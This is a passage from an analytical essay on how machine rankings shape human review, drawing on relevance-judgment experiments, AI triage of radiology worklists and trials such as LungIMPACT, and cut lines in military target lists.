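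The choice of assessor made a bigger difference than the order. Two groups of hired assessors judged the same 10,333 documents, all from ranked lists. Students at Waseda University in Japan found 46 percent relevant and professional labelers in China found 36 percent, compared with 31 percent for the people who wrote the queries. Assessors can also contradict themselves, as Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin note in *Relatively Relevant*. An officer who gives a different verdict when the same nomination returns at another rank may therefore be inconsistent rather than influenced by rank. Showing an effect of rank requires many such pairs of verdicts, with the changes mostly in one direction.

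### How earlier items shift the standard

A ranked list also determines which documents an assessor has seen before judging each one. In 2013, Scholer and colleagues tested whether the relevance of earlier documents changes people's standards for later ones. Their 82 participants each judged 48 documents on one of three topics, one at a time on a four-point scale, and could not go back to change an answer. The first 20 documents were of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the group, and the researchers used the remaining 28 to look for any effect.

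*Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz, 2015) summarizes the result from Scholer and colleagues: people who started with many highly relevant documents rated later documents lower, and people who started with poor ones rated them higher. Scholer and colleagues concluded that people form an internal standard from the first documents they see and adjust it as they see more varied ones. They recommended showing assessors documents of several relevance levels early on. The three kinds of beginning they tested were more extreme than those of most real lists, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary work.

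Such a shift could create position bias even in an officer who does not trust the machine. If the machine ranks valid targets first, the officer starts with strong cases and may then reject valid but less striking nominations further down. If it ranks by importance and the most important nominations happen to rest on weak evidence, the officer may lower the standard and approve invalid targets throughout the rest of the list.

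The item an assessor judged immediately before can have a different influence. Shokouhi and colleagues took 400 queries from Bing and chose three documents at random for each. One group of assessors rated only the third document. Two other groups rated it immediately after rating one of the first two. All 220 assessors used the labels "bad", "good" and "perfect".

After rating a document good or perfect, assessors tended to give the next relevant document the same label. After a bad one, they were less likely to rate the next document bad than assessors who had seen no earlier document. Shokouhi and colleagues argue that this is compatible with the 2013 result because a long run of good documents raises the general standard, while a single good document makes people expect another like it.

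The evidence is strong for documents that followed a good one and weaker for the others. Shokouhi and colleagues report *p*-values of 0.003 and 0.009 for bad and perfect predecessors, but with the two degrees of freedom they state, their test statistics give about 0.012 and 0.034. Both are still below the usual 5 percent threshold. Generous assessors could also have produced part of the pattern by rating both documents highly, but this doesn't explain the result for bad predecessors, because strict assessors should have rated both documents low.

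In target review, a standard set by the first nominations would appear as a gradual difference between queues that began well and queues that began badly, while carryover from the previous nomination would appear as runs of approvals. A good ranking also produces such runs by placing valid targets together, so they don't prove carryover unless the order is random.

In earlier experiments, which Sakai and colleagues also discuss, assessors avoided extreme scores at the start in case they needed them later. This habit matters less for approvals, since a yes-or-no decision has no extreme scores to save. It could reappear if officers had to rate their confidence.

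Language models used as reviewers may have the same problem. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) applies the 2013 idea of threshold priming to models that judge documents in batches, and *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) tries to reduce the effect by giving the models personalities. If a language model screened nominations before an officer saw them, testing only the officer for order effects would miss any that the model had introduced.

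### When following a ranking makes sense

Recruiters with a ranked list of applicants also have to combine the ranking with what they know themselves. Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, work out mathematically how a firm should do this. They did not test human recruiters, so their results show when deferring to a ranking is rational but not how often recruiters do it.

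In their model, the firm must pick one candidate and can't observe how good any of them is. It has an imperfect ranking and knows which candidates already have jobs. Employed candidates are more likely to be good but less likely to accept an offer. In the main version, one candidate is much better than the others, who are all equally good. The firm should then take either the highest-ranked candidate with a job or the highest-ranked one without. If it prefers one type, it should search for that type only down to a certain rank.

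How far down the list the firm should look depends on how accurate the ranking is. Suppose the firm prefers unemployed candidates, but the first candidate has a job. Its preference is strong enough to justify choosing a lower candidate if the best one is at most three times as likely to be first as to be in that lower place. If the ranking puts the best candidate first 50 percent of the time, second 25 percent and third 12.5 percent, the firm should consider the second candidate but not the third. If a better ranking puts the best candidate first 70 percent of the time and second 15 percent, the firm should ignore its own information and take the first candidate, employed or not.

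Officers can't apply the same reasoning to targets, because the ranking may measure something other than validity, and an officer, unlike the firm, can reject every option.

The model does show why an officer who learns little from the files might lean heavily on rank. The firm knows only one fact about each candidate and can't investigate further before choosing. An officer who only glances at a file is in a similar position. In this invented example, both files contain evidence against the target. An officer who glances at a file notices a hint that is twice as common in the files of invalid targets as in those of valid ones. An officer who reads the whole file finds evidence that is ten times as common in the files of invalid targets. The table gives the chance that the target is valid, calculated with Bayes' rule.

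| | High-ranked nomination | Low-ranked nomination |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by rank alone | 70% | 40% |
| After a glance | 54% | 25% |
| After a full reading | 19% | 6% |

Suppose the officer approves any target that seems more likely valid than not. After a glance at each file, the officer approves the high-ranked target and rejects the low-ranked one, although the evidence is the same. After reading both files in full, the officer rejects both targets. Real standards should be stricter than 50 percent, but the pattern is the same with a higher threshold and stronger starting beliefs. The less an officer learns from each file, the more the decision depends on rank, so it is hard to treat hasty examination and trust in the ranking as separate problems.

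### Which effects survive compulsory judgment

Requiring assessors to review every item removes the main effect that Feenberg and colleagues found, and also the cutoff effect if there is enough time. At 26 seconds per document, one of Sakai's queries took about 90 minutes to judge. If each target file took ten minutes, a list of the same length would take more than 34 hours to review.

The trust effect can persist when assessors judge every item, and the favor that assessors showed to highly ranked documents is consistent with it. However, a good ranking puts strong items first, and these could make assessors stricter with later items, which would also favor the top. Scholer's design could help distinguish the two explanations if reviewers believed the order was random, because they would have no reason to trust a high rank but could still become stricter after seeing strong early items.

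Part of the examination effect may also survive in how closely officers read each file. Shokouhi and colleagues found that the time people spend on an item is related to the item before it. Using six weeks of Bing records, they compared how long searchers stayed on the first and second pages they opened, leaving out visits of 16 to 29 seconds. Searchers who left the first page within 15 seconds also left the second within 15 seconds 44 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who stayed on the first for at least 30 seconds.

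Poor pages tend to appear together, which explains some of this difference. But people also spent different amounts of time on the same pages depending on whether they had opened another page first. The records can't rule out that impatient people leave every page quickly. Still, an officer who has dismissed one weak nomination at a glance might give the next one less time than it needs.

Reading times are hard to interpret, even when the software records them, because a short time can mean either expertise or neglect. In Sakai's study, the Waseda students averaged 21 seconds per document on ranked lists and the professional labelers averaged 41. The students were also more generous in their judgments, which might suggest carelessness. But the people who wrote the queries took only 26 seconds and were the strictest of all, probably because they knew what they were looking for.

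The people who wrote the queries understood them best, but they also made mistakes. They later reconsidered documents that they had opened and judged irrelevant but the hired assessors had judged relevant, and decided that almost half were relevant after all. Knowing about the disagreement may have influenced some of these reversals.

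## AI-prioritized worklists in radiology

Radiologists, like the assessors in Sakai's study, have to judge every item in their queue, because hospitals expect a report on each X-ray or scan. They often read the images in order of arrival. An AI triage tool checks each new image for signs of a condition, such as bleeding in the brain, and either moves suspicious images to the front of the queue or flags them for immediate reading. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 of these tools.

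The AI tool sets each image's priority, and the radiologist decides what the image shows. If rank affects only when an image is read, a low place in the queue should delay the radiologist's interpretation without changing it.

### What a flag gains and a miss loses

In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues calculate how much time a triage tool saves. Their software, QuCAD, models images as customers in a queue and radiologists as servers.

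In the simplest model, images arrive at random and one radiologist reads them, taking *T* minutes on average whether or not the patient is ill. When a flagged image arrives, the radiologist stops reading any unflagged image and returns to it later. The traffic intensity, ρ, is the arrival rate divided by the reading rate. When ρ is 0.8, the radiologist is busy 80 percent of the time.

The share of images that the tool flags is

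*q* = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Here π is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. Se is the tool's sensitivity, the share of images showing the condition that it flags, and Sp is its specificity, the share of images without the condition that it does not flag. The false-positive rate is 1 − Sp.

The average waits are

First in, first out: *W* = *T* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Flagged images: *W*₊ = *T* × *q*ρ / (1 − *q*ρ)

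Unflagged images: *W*₋ = (*W* − *q* × *W*₊) / (1 − *q*)

The first two formulas have the same form because flagged images never wait for unflagged ones, so they form their own smaller queue. The third holds because changing the order doesn't change the average wait over all images when reading times are alike. Thompson and colleagues use a more general method for the unflagged images that can also handle several radiologists and emergencies.

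Suppose an image arrives every 12.5 minutes on average and takes 10 minutes to read, so ρ is 0.8. One patient in ten has the condition, and the tool has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 89 percent, so it flags 19.4 percent of images. This table shows what happens to 1,000 images.

| Images | Number | Wait without the tool | Wait with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 95 | 40 min | 2 min |
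| Diseased, missed | 5 | 40 min | 49 min |
| Healthy, flagged | 99 | 40 min | 2 min |
| Healthy, unflagged | 801 | 40 min | 49 min |

Each flagged image is read about 38 minutes sooner, and each unflagged one about 9 minutes later. The total time saved and the total time lost are equal, at roughly 7,400 minutes. Patients with the condition wait an average of 4 minutes instead of 40. That average includes the five patients the tool missed, who wait longer than they would have without it.

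Thompson and colleagues write that a tool like this saves about an hour in a clinic this busy, but their formulas and summary plot both give about 36 minutes. In a quiet clinic (ρ = 0.3), the formulas give a saving of only about 3 minutes, because there is hardly any queue to reorder. The saving also shrinks if radiologists finish the image they are reading before turning to a flagged one, since flagged images then wait about 9.5 minutes in this example instead of 2.

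A tool can catch more cases by flagging more images, but each patient it still misses then waits longer. If sensitivity rises to 99 percent and the false-positive rate to 50 percent, the tool misses one patient in 1,000 instead of five, but that patient waits 79 minutes on average because many false positives are read first.

### A maximum waiting time

In *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) examined the longest waits as well as the average ones. They simulated about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from 1,408 examinations at a university hospital in Hamburg. The AI screened for eight findings, which two radiologists had ranked by urgency. The most urgent was pneumothorax, air in the space around the lung that can make it collapse.

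Baltruschat and colleagues tested the AI at two settings. One kept the false-positive rate at 5 percent for each finding and missed 18 percent of pneumothoraces. The other missed 5 percent of cases of each finding but raised more false alarms. The researchers also tested a maximum waiting time, after which an X-ray went to the front of the list regardless of the AI's result. The table gives the time from X-ray to finished report in minutes.

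| Order of the list | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-ray, average | Normal X-ray, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| AI with few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| AI with few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| AI with few false alarms and a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| AI that makes no mistakes | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

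Prioritization more than halved the average wait for a report on pneumothorax cases, but it lengthened the longest wait by almost five hours because cases the AI missed were placed at the bottom of the list. Reducing the number of misses didn't help, which is consistent with the queueing arithmetic. Setting a limit on waiting time reversed most of the increase in the longest wait and added only three minutes to the average.

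Baltruschat and colleagues say that the limit brought the longest time for pneumothorax back to the current standard, but it was still an hour and a half longer than under first in, first out. For congestion, the longest time was 1,357 minutes with the limit and 916 under first in, first out. Each maximum is a single case out of a million, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

A maximum wait protects cases the AI missed because it applies regardless of how the AI classified them. It needs spare reading capacity, though. If most images reach the limit before anyone reads them, they all get top priority and the list goes back to order of arrival.

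### Several tools sharing one queue

Hospitals have begun to run more than one triage tool on the same list, each for a different condition. Mastrianni and colleagues extended QuCAD to this case, using brain scans as their example. Some patients had one of three urgent conditions: a blocked major artery, a subdural hemorrhage (bleeding between the brain's outer coverings) or a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding into the space around the brain).

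When the only AI tool was for blocked arteries, patients with a subdural hemorrhage waited longer than they did without AI. Adding a tool for subdural hemorrhage made their wait shorter than it was without AI, and only slightly lengthened the wait for patients with blocked arteries. But neither tool was designed to detect subarachnoid hemorrhage, so patients with that condition now fell behind both other groups. With the study's default values, a traffic intensity of 0.8 and reading times of 30 minutes, the formulas above give them an average wait of about 144 minutes, compared with 120 without AI. Patients with the other two conditions would wait less than 20 minutes.

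Hospitals can treat all flagged images alike or rank them by the urgency of the suspected condition. Mastrianni and colleagues found that ranking them saved more time for the most urgent condition but less for the next most urgent. Ranking made almost no difference to patients with subarachnoid hemorrhage, who were at the back of the queue either way. These patients benefited when the tool for detecting subdural hemorrhage raised more false alarms, because it analyzed the same kind of scan and mistakenly moved some of theirs to the front.

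These results come from simulations and queueing theory, not from a clinic that runs several tools, but the mechanism is simple enough to apply elsewhere. If target software has detectors for missile launchers and command posts but none for some other urgent kind of target, each added detector pushes that other kind further back in the queue. An evaluation that measured only launchers and command posts would still show an improvement.

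### The LungIMPACT trial

The largest trial of a reordered worklist is LungIMPACT, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 as *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. It took place in five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024 and covered chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. A suspicious X-ray normally leads to a CT scan and then to a specialist clinic.

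In both arms of the trial, an AI tool called qXR analyzed every X-ray, and the person writing the report could see its markings. The arms differed only in prioritization. A random draw assigned each weekday at each site to one arm or the other. On prioritization days, the software also sent a notice to the worklist for each X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. Radiographers, who take the X-rays, could flag worrying ones themselves on any day.

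Woznitza and colleagues excluded 4,405 of the trial's 97,731 X-rays because of data problems or failed randomization. They analyzed the remaining 93,326, from 86,945 patients, with 45,987 in the prioritization arm and 47,339 in the other. The table shows median times from the X-ray. The ratio compares geometric means, which are less distorted by very long waits than ordinary averages are, and a ratio below 1 means prioritization was faster.

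| Time from X-ray to | Without prioritization | With prioritization | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Any CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
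| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

Reports came about 13 hours sooner, but no later step became significantly faster, and the stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ significantly. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals using AI on these X-rays should leave out worklist prioritization, which adds cost and complexity.

The finding of no effect is firmer for CT scans than for diagnosis. Only 558 patients had lung cancer, so the trial can't rule out that prioritization shortened the time to diagnosis by up to 17 percent, or about a week. In the CT comparison, many patients had scans weeks or months after the X-ray for unrelated reasons, which could hide an effect on the scans it prompted. But the scans within 14 days, which were more likely to result from the X-ray, came no sooner with prioritization.

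AI error is an unlikely explanation. The AI flagged the X-ray as abnormal in 503 of the 558 cancers, so most patients with cancer on prioritization days should have received the notice. More likely, an earlier report only moved patients into the next queue sooner. Under English guidance, patients should have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 241 patients in the prioritization arm and 236 in the other did. In an earlier, smaller trial, members of the same team had radiographers report X-rays immediately and send patients for a same-day CT scan. This cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

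In the same data, patients with lung cancer waited a median of 38 days for a diagnosis when both the AI and the report had called the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when both had called it normal. This difference can't be attributed to the AI's flag alone, because cancers that neither detected are harder to diagnose whatever order the X-rays are read in. The random assignment of days avoids this confounding.

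### Did prioritization change decisions?

LungIMPACT tested speed, but it also recorded what happened to patients after the X-ray. If a place at the front of the list made an X-ray look more suspicious, patients in the prioritization arm should have had more referrals and scans. The counts below come from Woznitza and colleagues. The percentages, which are not findings of the trial, are those counts divided by the number of patients in each arm (42,833 in the prioritization arm and 44,112 in the other).

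| Patients with | Prioritization | No prioritization |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 1,215 (2.84%) | 1,284 (2.91%) |
| CT scan within 14 days | 1,452 (3.39%) | 1,314 (2.98%) |
| CT scan after an X-ray coded for CT referral | 505 (1.18%) | 495 (1.12%) |
| CT scan at any time | 6,674 (15.6%) | 6,673 (15.1%) |

Urgent referrals were slightly less common with prioritization, which is the opposite of what a trust effect would produce. The difference is well within the range expected by chance.

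Patients in the prioritization arm were about 14 percent more likely to have a CT scan within 14 days. If every patient were an independent observation, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials, but the gap still does not show a change in judgment.

Reporting X-rays earlier can increase the number of scans within the 14-day window without changing anyone's opinion, because a scan that would have happened on day 15 may happen on day 14 instead. A uniform shift of half a day would probably not explain the excess of about 176 scans. The other arm had about 94 scans a day during the window, so such a shift would add roughly 50. But reports on the flagged X-rays may have come much more than half a day earlier, and those X-rays were the most likely to lead to a scan.

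The patients were also not independent observations. Everyone who had an X-ray at one site on the same day was in the same arm and shared the same staff, backlog and free scanner slots. If the prioritization days happened to have more spare capacity, more patients would have had early scans on those days. The effective sample size is closer to the number of days at each site than to the number of patients, so the simple calculation makes the gap look more unlikely than it is.

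The CT referral code comes closest to recording the reader's own decision, because it means that the radiology department recommended a scan. The rate of X-rays with this code was about 5 percent higher with prioritization. A simple 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 percent lower to 19 percent higher, and accounting for the assignment by day could widen it. Staff also didn't always use the code. There is no sign of a large effect on judgment in these figures, but they don't rule out a modest one.

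The design also made a trust effect less likely to appear. Readers could see the AI's markings in both arms, so an image's place at the front of the list gave them no further information about the AI's opinion. If they trusted the markings too much, they would have done so in both arms, and the comparison would not have revealed it. An officer who sees a nomination's rank but not the reasons for it might be more influenced by the rank.

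The readers' reports differed from the AI's findings on 28,261 X-rays, or 30 percent. According to the trial's abstract, expert reviewers identified actionable findings in 6,750 of these cases, but the recommendations that Woznitza and colleagues list add up to 4,994. The difference, 1,756, is exactly the number of disagreements that nobody reviewed. A more direct test for a rank effect would compare how often readers overruled the same kind of AI finding on days with and without prioritization.

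### Faster reports for pulmonary embolism

Studies of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, appear to contradict LungIMPACT. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) examined 11,252 chest CT scans at the University of Chicago from before and after the hospital introduced a triage tool. During working hours, the average time to a first report on scans that showed an embolism fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes, a reduction of 22 minutes (95 percent confidence interval about 6 to 39). On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell by 3 minutes, which could easily have been chance.

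Queueing theory predicts this difference, because scans arrived faster during working hours. When Thompson and colleagues put the Chicago data into QuCAD, it predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times. The agreement depends on the assumption that three radiologists were on duty, but the department could say only that it usually had three or four. With four, the model predicted almost no saving in working hours.

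The Chicago study also compared two periods instead of randomizing, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to its results. Thompson and colleagues excluded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because the recorded report time came before the recorded end of the scan.

They also summarize earlier studies, whose results conflict:

| Study | Scans | Change in time to report |
|---|---|---|
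| Schmuelling and colleagues, 2021 | Suspected embolism | 7 minutes faster, not significant |
| Batra and colleagues, 2023 | Suspected embolism | 12 minutes faster, significant |
| Rothenberg and colleagues, 2023 | Suspected embolism | From 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, not significant |
| Topff and colleagues, 2023 | Embolism found by accident | Median from 7,772 to 148 minutes |
| Savage and colleagues, 2024 | Embolism found by accident | No significant change |

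Differences in workload could explain much of this variation. The reduction that Topff's team found, from more than five days to two and a half hours, was possible only because the scans had been waiting for days.

These results are consistent with LungIMPACT, which also found faster reports, but the studies measured different endpoints. A report of an embolism is a diagnosis, so doctors can start treatment once they have it. In Yee's *AI reduces report turnaround time for PE-positive CTPA exams*, Batra's team stresses the benefit to patients of prompt treatment with drugs that prevent clotting. A suspicious chest X-ray, by contrast, leads to another test with its own waiting list. The Chicago study did not measure whether patients did better, and assumed that the tool did not change the later steps of their care.

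### Ordering patients before the scan

Triage tools usually sort images that already exist. *AI-Driven Imaging Queue Prioritization in the Emergency Department* (Kim, 2026) describes a Stanford project that instead sorts emergency patients waiting for a CT scan. When a doctor orders the scan, a model predicts how likely it is to show something that calls for action. The researchers tested this in a simulation of real emergency department operations.

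DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases* covers almost 21,000 scans. For scans that required action, the median wait fell by about 11 minutes and the 90th percentile fell by 43 minutes. The share of these scans with results within an hour rose from 48 to 57 percent.

The median wait also fell by about 6 minutes for the other scans, but their 90th percentile rose by 14 minutes. Reordering can shorten the typical wait for both groups if a minority of scans waits much longer, so a hospital that monitored only medians would miss those delays. The project had not yet tested the system on real patients.

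Triage before imaging gives mistakes more opportunity to do harm, because there is no image yet to alert a radiologist. The same would be true of software that decided which areas a drone should photograph first. Officers couldn't correct its ranking by careful review if the photographs that would change their minds hadn't been taken.

### Does rank cost only time?

LungIMPACT fits the idea that, when someone eventually reads every case, a low rank only delays a case. Prioritization clearly changed the timing of readers' reports but had no clear effect on their decisions. The idea fails for lists that nobody finishes, because the last items never get a verdict. Even for finished lists, it depends on two assumptions.

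In radiology, the right answer stays the same while a scan waits to be read. A tumor will still be there two days later, though it may have grown. In a target queue, a vehicle may have driven away from the place in the photograph, or civilians may have moved into a building. An officer who reviews the nomination late and relies on the old evidence could approve a target that was valid when the machine nominated it but no longer is. The delay would then have caused a wrong approval, even though the officer judged the file as they would have at the top of the list.

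The other assumption is that readers examine late items as closely as early ones. A Singapore study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about this. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays again, but this time AI put the most urgent first and drafted the reports.

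The median time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 563 to 19 minutes for critical X-rays and from 672 to 64 minutes for normal ones. Reordering alone can't speed up every category, so much of the drop must come from faster work. For X-rays that the AI classed as normal, the median time radiologists spent on each one fell from 2 minutes in the first session to 12 seconds in the second. For critical X-rays, it fell only from 3 minutes to just under 2.

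Reading time therefore fell by the largest percentage for the X-rays at the bottom of the list, but their rank may not be the reason. The radiologists could see that the AI had found nothing in these X-rays, and a ready-made normal report takes little time to approve. Sridharan and colleagues introduced the new order and the drafting tool together and acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

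Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 47 percent of cases, which the researchers take as a sign of continued vigilance. But radiologists added a finding of their own in only 3 percent of cases. The AI may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have looked less carefully where it had found nothing. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether 12 seconds was enough.

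## The cut line in the joint target list

Radiologists eventually read every image on their worklists, but military planners often have more targets than their forces can attack. The cut line marks how far down the prioritized list they expect the available aircraft and weapons to reach. A target's rank can influence its validation only if the ranking comes first.

### From nomination to approved list

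The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) set out the US procedure. The joint force commander, who leads an operation involving several military services, begins by setting objectives and priorities. Several others do the rest of the work. The components in the table are the land, air, sea and special operations forces under that commander.

| Step | Who acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
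| Proposal | Components and the commander's staff | Possible targets that need more research |
| Development | Target analysts | Candidate targets, not yet validated |
| Vetting (optional) | Intelligence agencies, if the commander asks | Advice on what the target is and how certain that is |
| Validation | A validation board or similar body | The joint target list, or a restricted list for targets with limits on how forces may attack them |
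| Nomination for attack | Components, supporting commands, national agencies and the commander's staff | Validated targets put forward for a set period |
| Ranking | Usually the air component, with liaison officers from the others | A draft prioritized list with a cut line |
| Approval | The joint force commander | The joint integrated prioritized target list |

The doctrine uses "nomination" for both the first proposal of a target and the later request to attack it. Only the first kind still needs validation, which covers the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

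The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would overload the intelligence agencies. They reserve vetting for targets that analysts may have misidentified or that civilians may also use, so the agencies' limited attention goes to doubtful targets rather than important ones. The commander doesn't have to follow the agencies' conclusions.

In this procedure, the board validates targets before they are ranked, so a target's place on the prioritized list can't influence its validation. But expected importance already affects which files reach the board, because analysts concentrate on developing targets whose loss would hurt the enemy most.

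Rank also affects how much scrutiny a target gets after validation. Staff calculate which weapons to use in the most detail only for targets nominated for attack or on the prioritized list. Intelligence agencies should have a chance to raise their concerns again if much time has passed since validation, and forces are supposed to confirm earlier decisions before they strike. These later checks should make an invalid target near the top less likely to stay on the list, if the people doing them don't assume that the board has already settled whether the target is valid.

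The sequence is less likely to be followed for targets that appear unexpectedly. Staff may have to identify one, validate it and decide how urgent it is in the same short period. The doctrine sets the same general standards for these targets but allows less detail. Software such as the Maven Smart System could reverse the order, because it can generate and rank targets before officers review them.

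### What the cut line does

An older manual, the U.S. Army's *FM 6-20-10*, describes how the line worked when the XVIII Airborne Corps led a joint task force. Each component sent its ranked nominations to the air commander, who added his own targets and ranked everything against the available assets. The resulting proposed list had a projected cut line "showing which targets will not be struck". A coordination board then examined the proposal. The components' representatives on the board had copies of their own units' nominations and could object before the task force commander made the final decision.

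The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the line less firmly, as an estimate of the resources available. Forces may skip a target above the line or attack one below it. If a mobile missile launcher suddenly appears, they may divert aircraft from a planned target to attack the launcher. A target left off the list may also become more important during the day. Planners may schedule attacks out of priority order, for example when one attack has to precede another.

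The cut line applies to targets that someone has already validated, and those below it have to wait for a weapon. A shortage of reviewers creates a different line, between targets that get checked and targets that don't, so nobody has established whether the targets below it are valid.

### Time to review 100 of 400 nominations

Suppose software ranks 400 nominations by importance and officers have time to review 100. They read each one they review with equal care and approve 80 percent, whatever the rank. The table shows which ranks their approvals come from if they work down from the top, if they review 100 chosen at random, and if they have time for all 400.

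| Machine rank | Approvals, working from the top | Expected approvals, random order | Expected approvals, all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 101–200 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 201–300 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 301–400 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

With the list in machine order, all 80 approvals come from the machine's top quarter. If the list were shuffled, about 20 would, usually between 13 and 27. Rank therefore determines which 80 of some 320 acceptable nominations are approved, even though no officer is biased. In the formula for approvals, once an officer reaches a nomination, the chance of examination is 1 and the chance of approval after examination is 0.8 at every rank. Only *r*(*k*), the chance that an officer reaches the nomination, changes, falling from 1 at rank 100 to 0 at rank 101.

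These officers approved 80 percent of the first ten nominations and 80 percent of the last ten they reached, so an inspector who checked their decisions would find nothing wrong. The cutoff is visible only in the 300 nominations without a verdict. If the records kept approvals and rejections but dropped unread files, no one could see the cutoff or compare cases just above and just below it.

### When ranking first changes the outcome

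Forces may attack the same targets whether nominations are ranked before or after validation. Suppose there are 400 nominations and enough weapons for 50 targets. If a board validates first, it reviews all 400, finds 320 valid, and planners take the 50 of these with the highest scores. If the software ranks first, using the same scores, officers who work from the top and apply the same standard of review find the same 50 by about rank 63. Validating first takes more than six times as many reviews.

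The outcomes differ when review time is scarcer than weapons. If there are enough weapons for 150 targets, validating first allows 150 attacks, while officers who have time to review only the top 100 nominations approve 80. The commander might then press the officers to work faster, and they could approve more targets because they are reading less carefully.

The order of ranking and review also matters when reviewers learn something that should change a target's priority. An analyst may discover that a fuel depot is empty, or that an ordinary-looking relay station connects an entire air defense network. Under the doctrine, planners rank targets after analysts have researched them, so the relay station can move up. Software that ranks unreviewed nominations has to score the station without this information, and if the score is low, no analyst opens the station's file and corrects it.

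### Errors in the score near the line

A small scoring error can exclude a nomination just above the line, whereas excluding one far above it takes a much larger error. Suppose true importance runs from 0 to 100, with four nominations in each one-point interval. Officers can still review 100 nominations, which puts the line at 75. The machine scores a random half of the nominations five points too high and the other half five points too low.

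Every nomination that deserves 80 or more still clears the line, and every nomination that deserves less than 70 still misses it. Ten of the 20 that deserve between 70 and 75 rise above the line and displace ten of the 20 that deserve between 75 and 80. The next table repeats the calculation for errors of ten points and for random order.

| Order of review | Places taken by the wrong nominations | Average true importance of those reviewed |
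|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 0 of 100 | 87.5 |
| Errors of 5 points | 10 of 100 | 87.0 |
| Errors of 10 points | 20 of 100 | 85.5 |
| Random order | 75 of 100 | 50.0 |

At an approval rate of 80 percent, five-point errors lead officers to approve eight targets in place of eight more important ones. The number depends on how many nominations score near the line. If there were 12 nominations per point between 70 and 80 instead of four, the same errors would misplace 30.

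These swaps barely lower the average because the nominations that change places have similar importance. Large errors do more damage, and review mostly catches overestimates. If the software scores an unimportant warehouse at 95 instead of 60, an officer reads the file and can catch the mistake, but if it scores a headquarters at 60 instead of 95, the file falls below the line and nobody reads it. A developer who improved the software only from officers' corrections would therefore learn little about underestimates.

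### How long a low-ranked nomination waits

A nomination below the line may get another chance the next day. In the example, suppose 100 new nominations arrive daily, spread evenly over the same range of importance, and officers again review the top 100 of those waiting. A nomination that starts at rank *k* moves up 100 places when officers clear the top of the list, but about *k*/4 new nominations enter above it. Its wait is therefore

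Days until review = (*k* − 100) / (100 − *k*/4)

for any *k* between 100 and 400. A nomination at rank 200 waits two days, one at rank 300 waits eight, and one at rank 380 waits 56. The nomination at rank 400 never reaches an officer, because as many new nominations enter above it each day as the officers remove.

Targets just below the cutoff are therefore delayed briefly, while those near the bottom are in effect rejected without anyone having decided to reject them. After 56 days, the evidence in a target's file may also be out of date.

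### Scarce weapons and linked targets

A commander with too few weapons has to leave some valid targets alone. Without a cut line, attacks would stop wherever the day's resources ran out, perhaps after some had been used on trivial targets. The example also shows that officers who use a score with errors of ten points choose far more important nominations than they would by chance. Publishing the line lets each component see which of its targets the force doesn't expect to attack, so that it can object or look for another way to deal with them.

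These arguments support a line based on good estimates of importance that the commander's staff can see and change. They give less support to a line that software sets by scoring each target separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that a target's real importance lies in its relationship to other targets, and they warn commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make the whole list ineffective.

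Suppose an enemy supply route can use any of three bridges, so cutting it requires destroying all three. The software scores them at 78, 76 and 74. If the cut line is 75, forces destroy two bridges and the supplies cross the third. The two attacks use up weapons and endanger people nearby for almost no military benefit. A planner could avoid this by moving the third bridge above the line or taking the other two off the list, but may not know the third bridge exists if the list shows only targets above 75.

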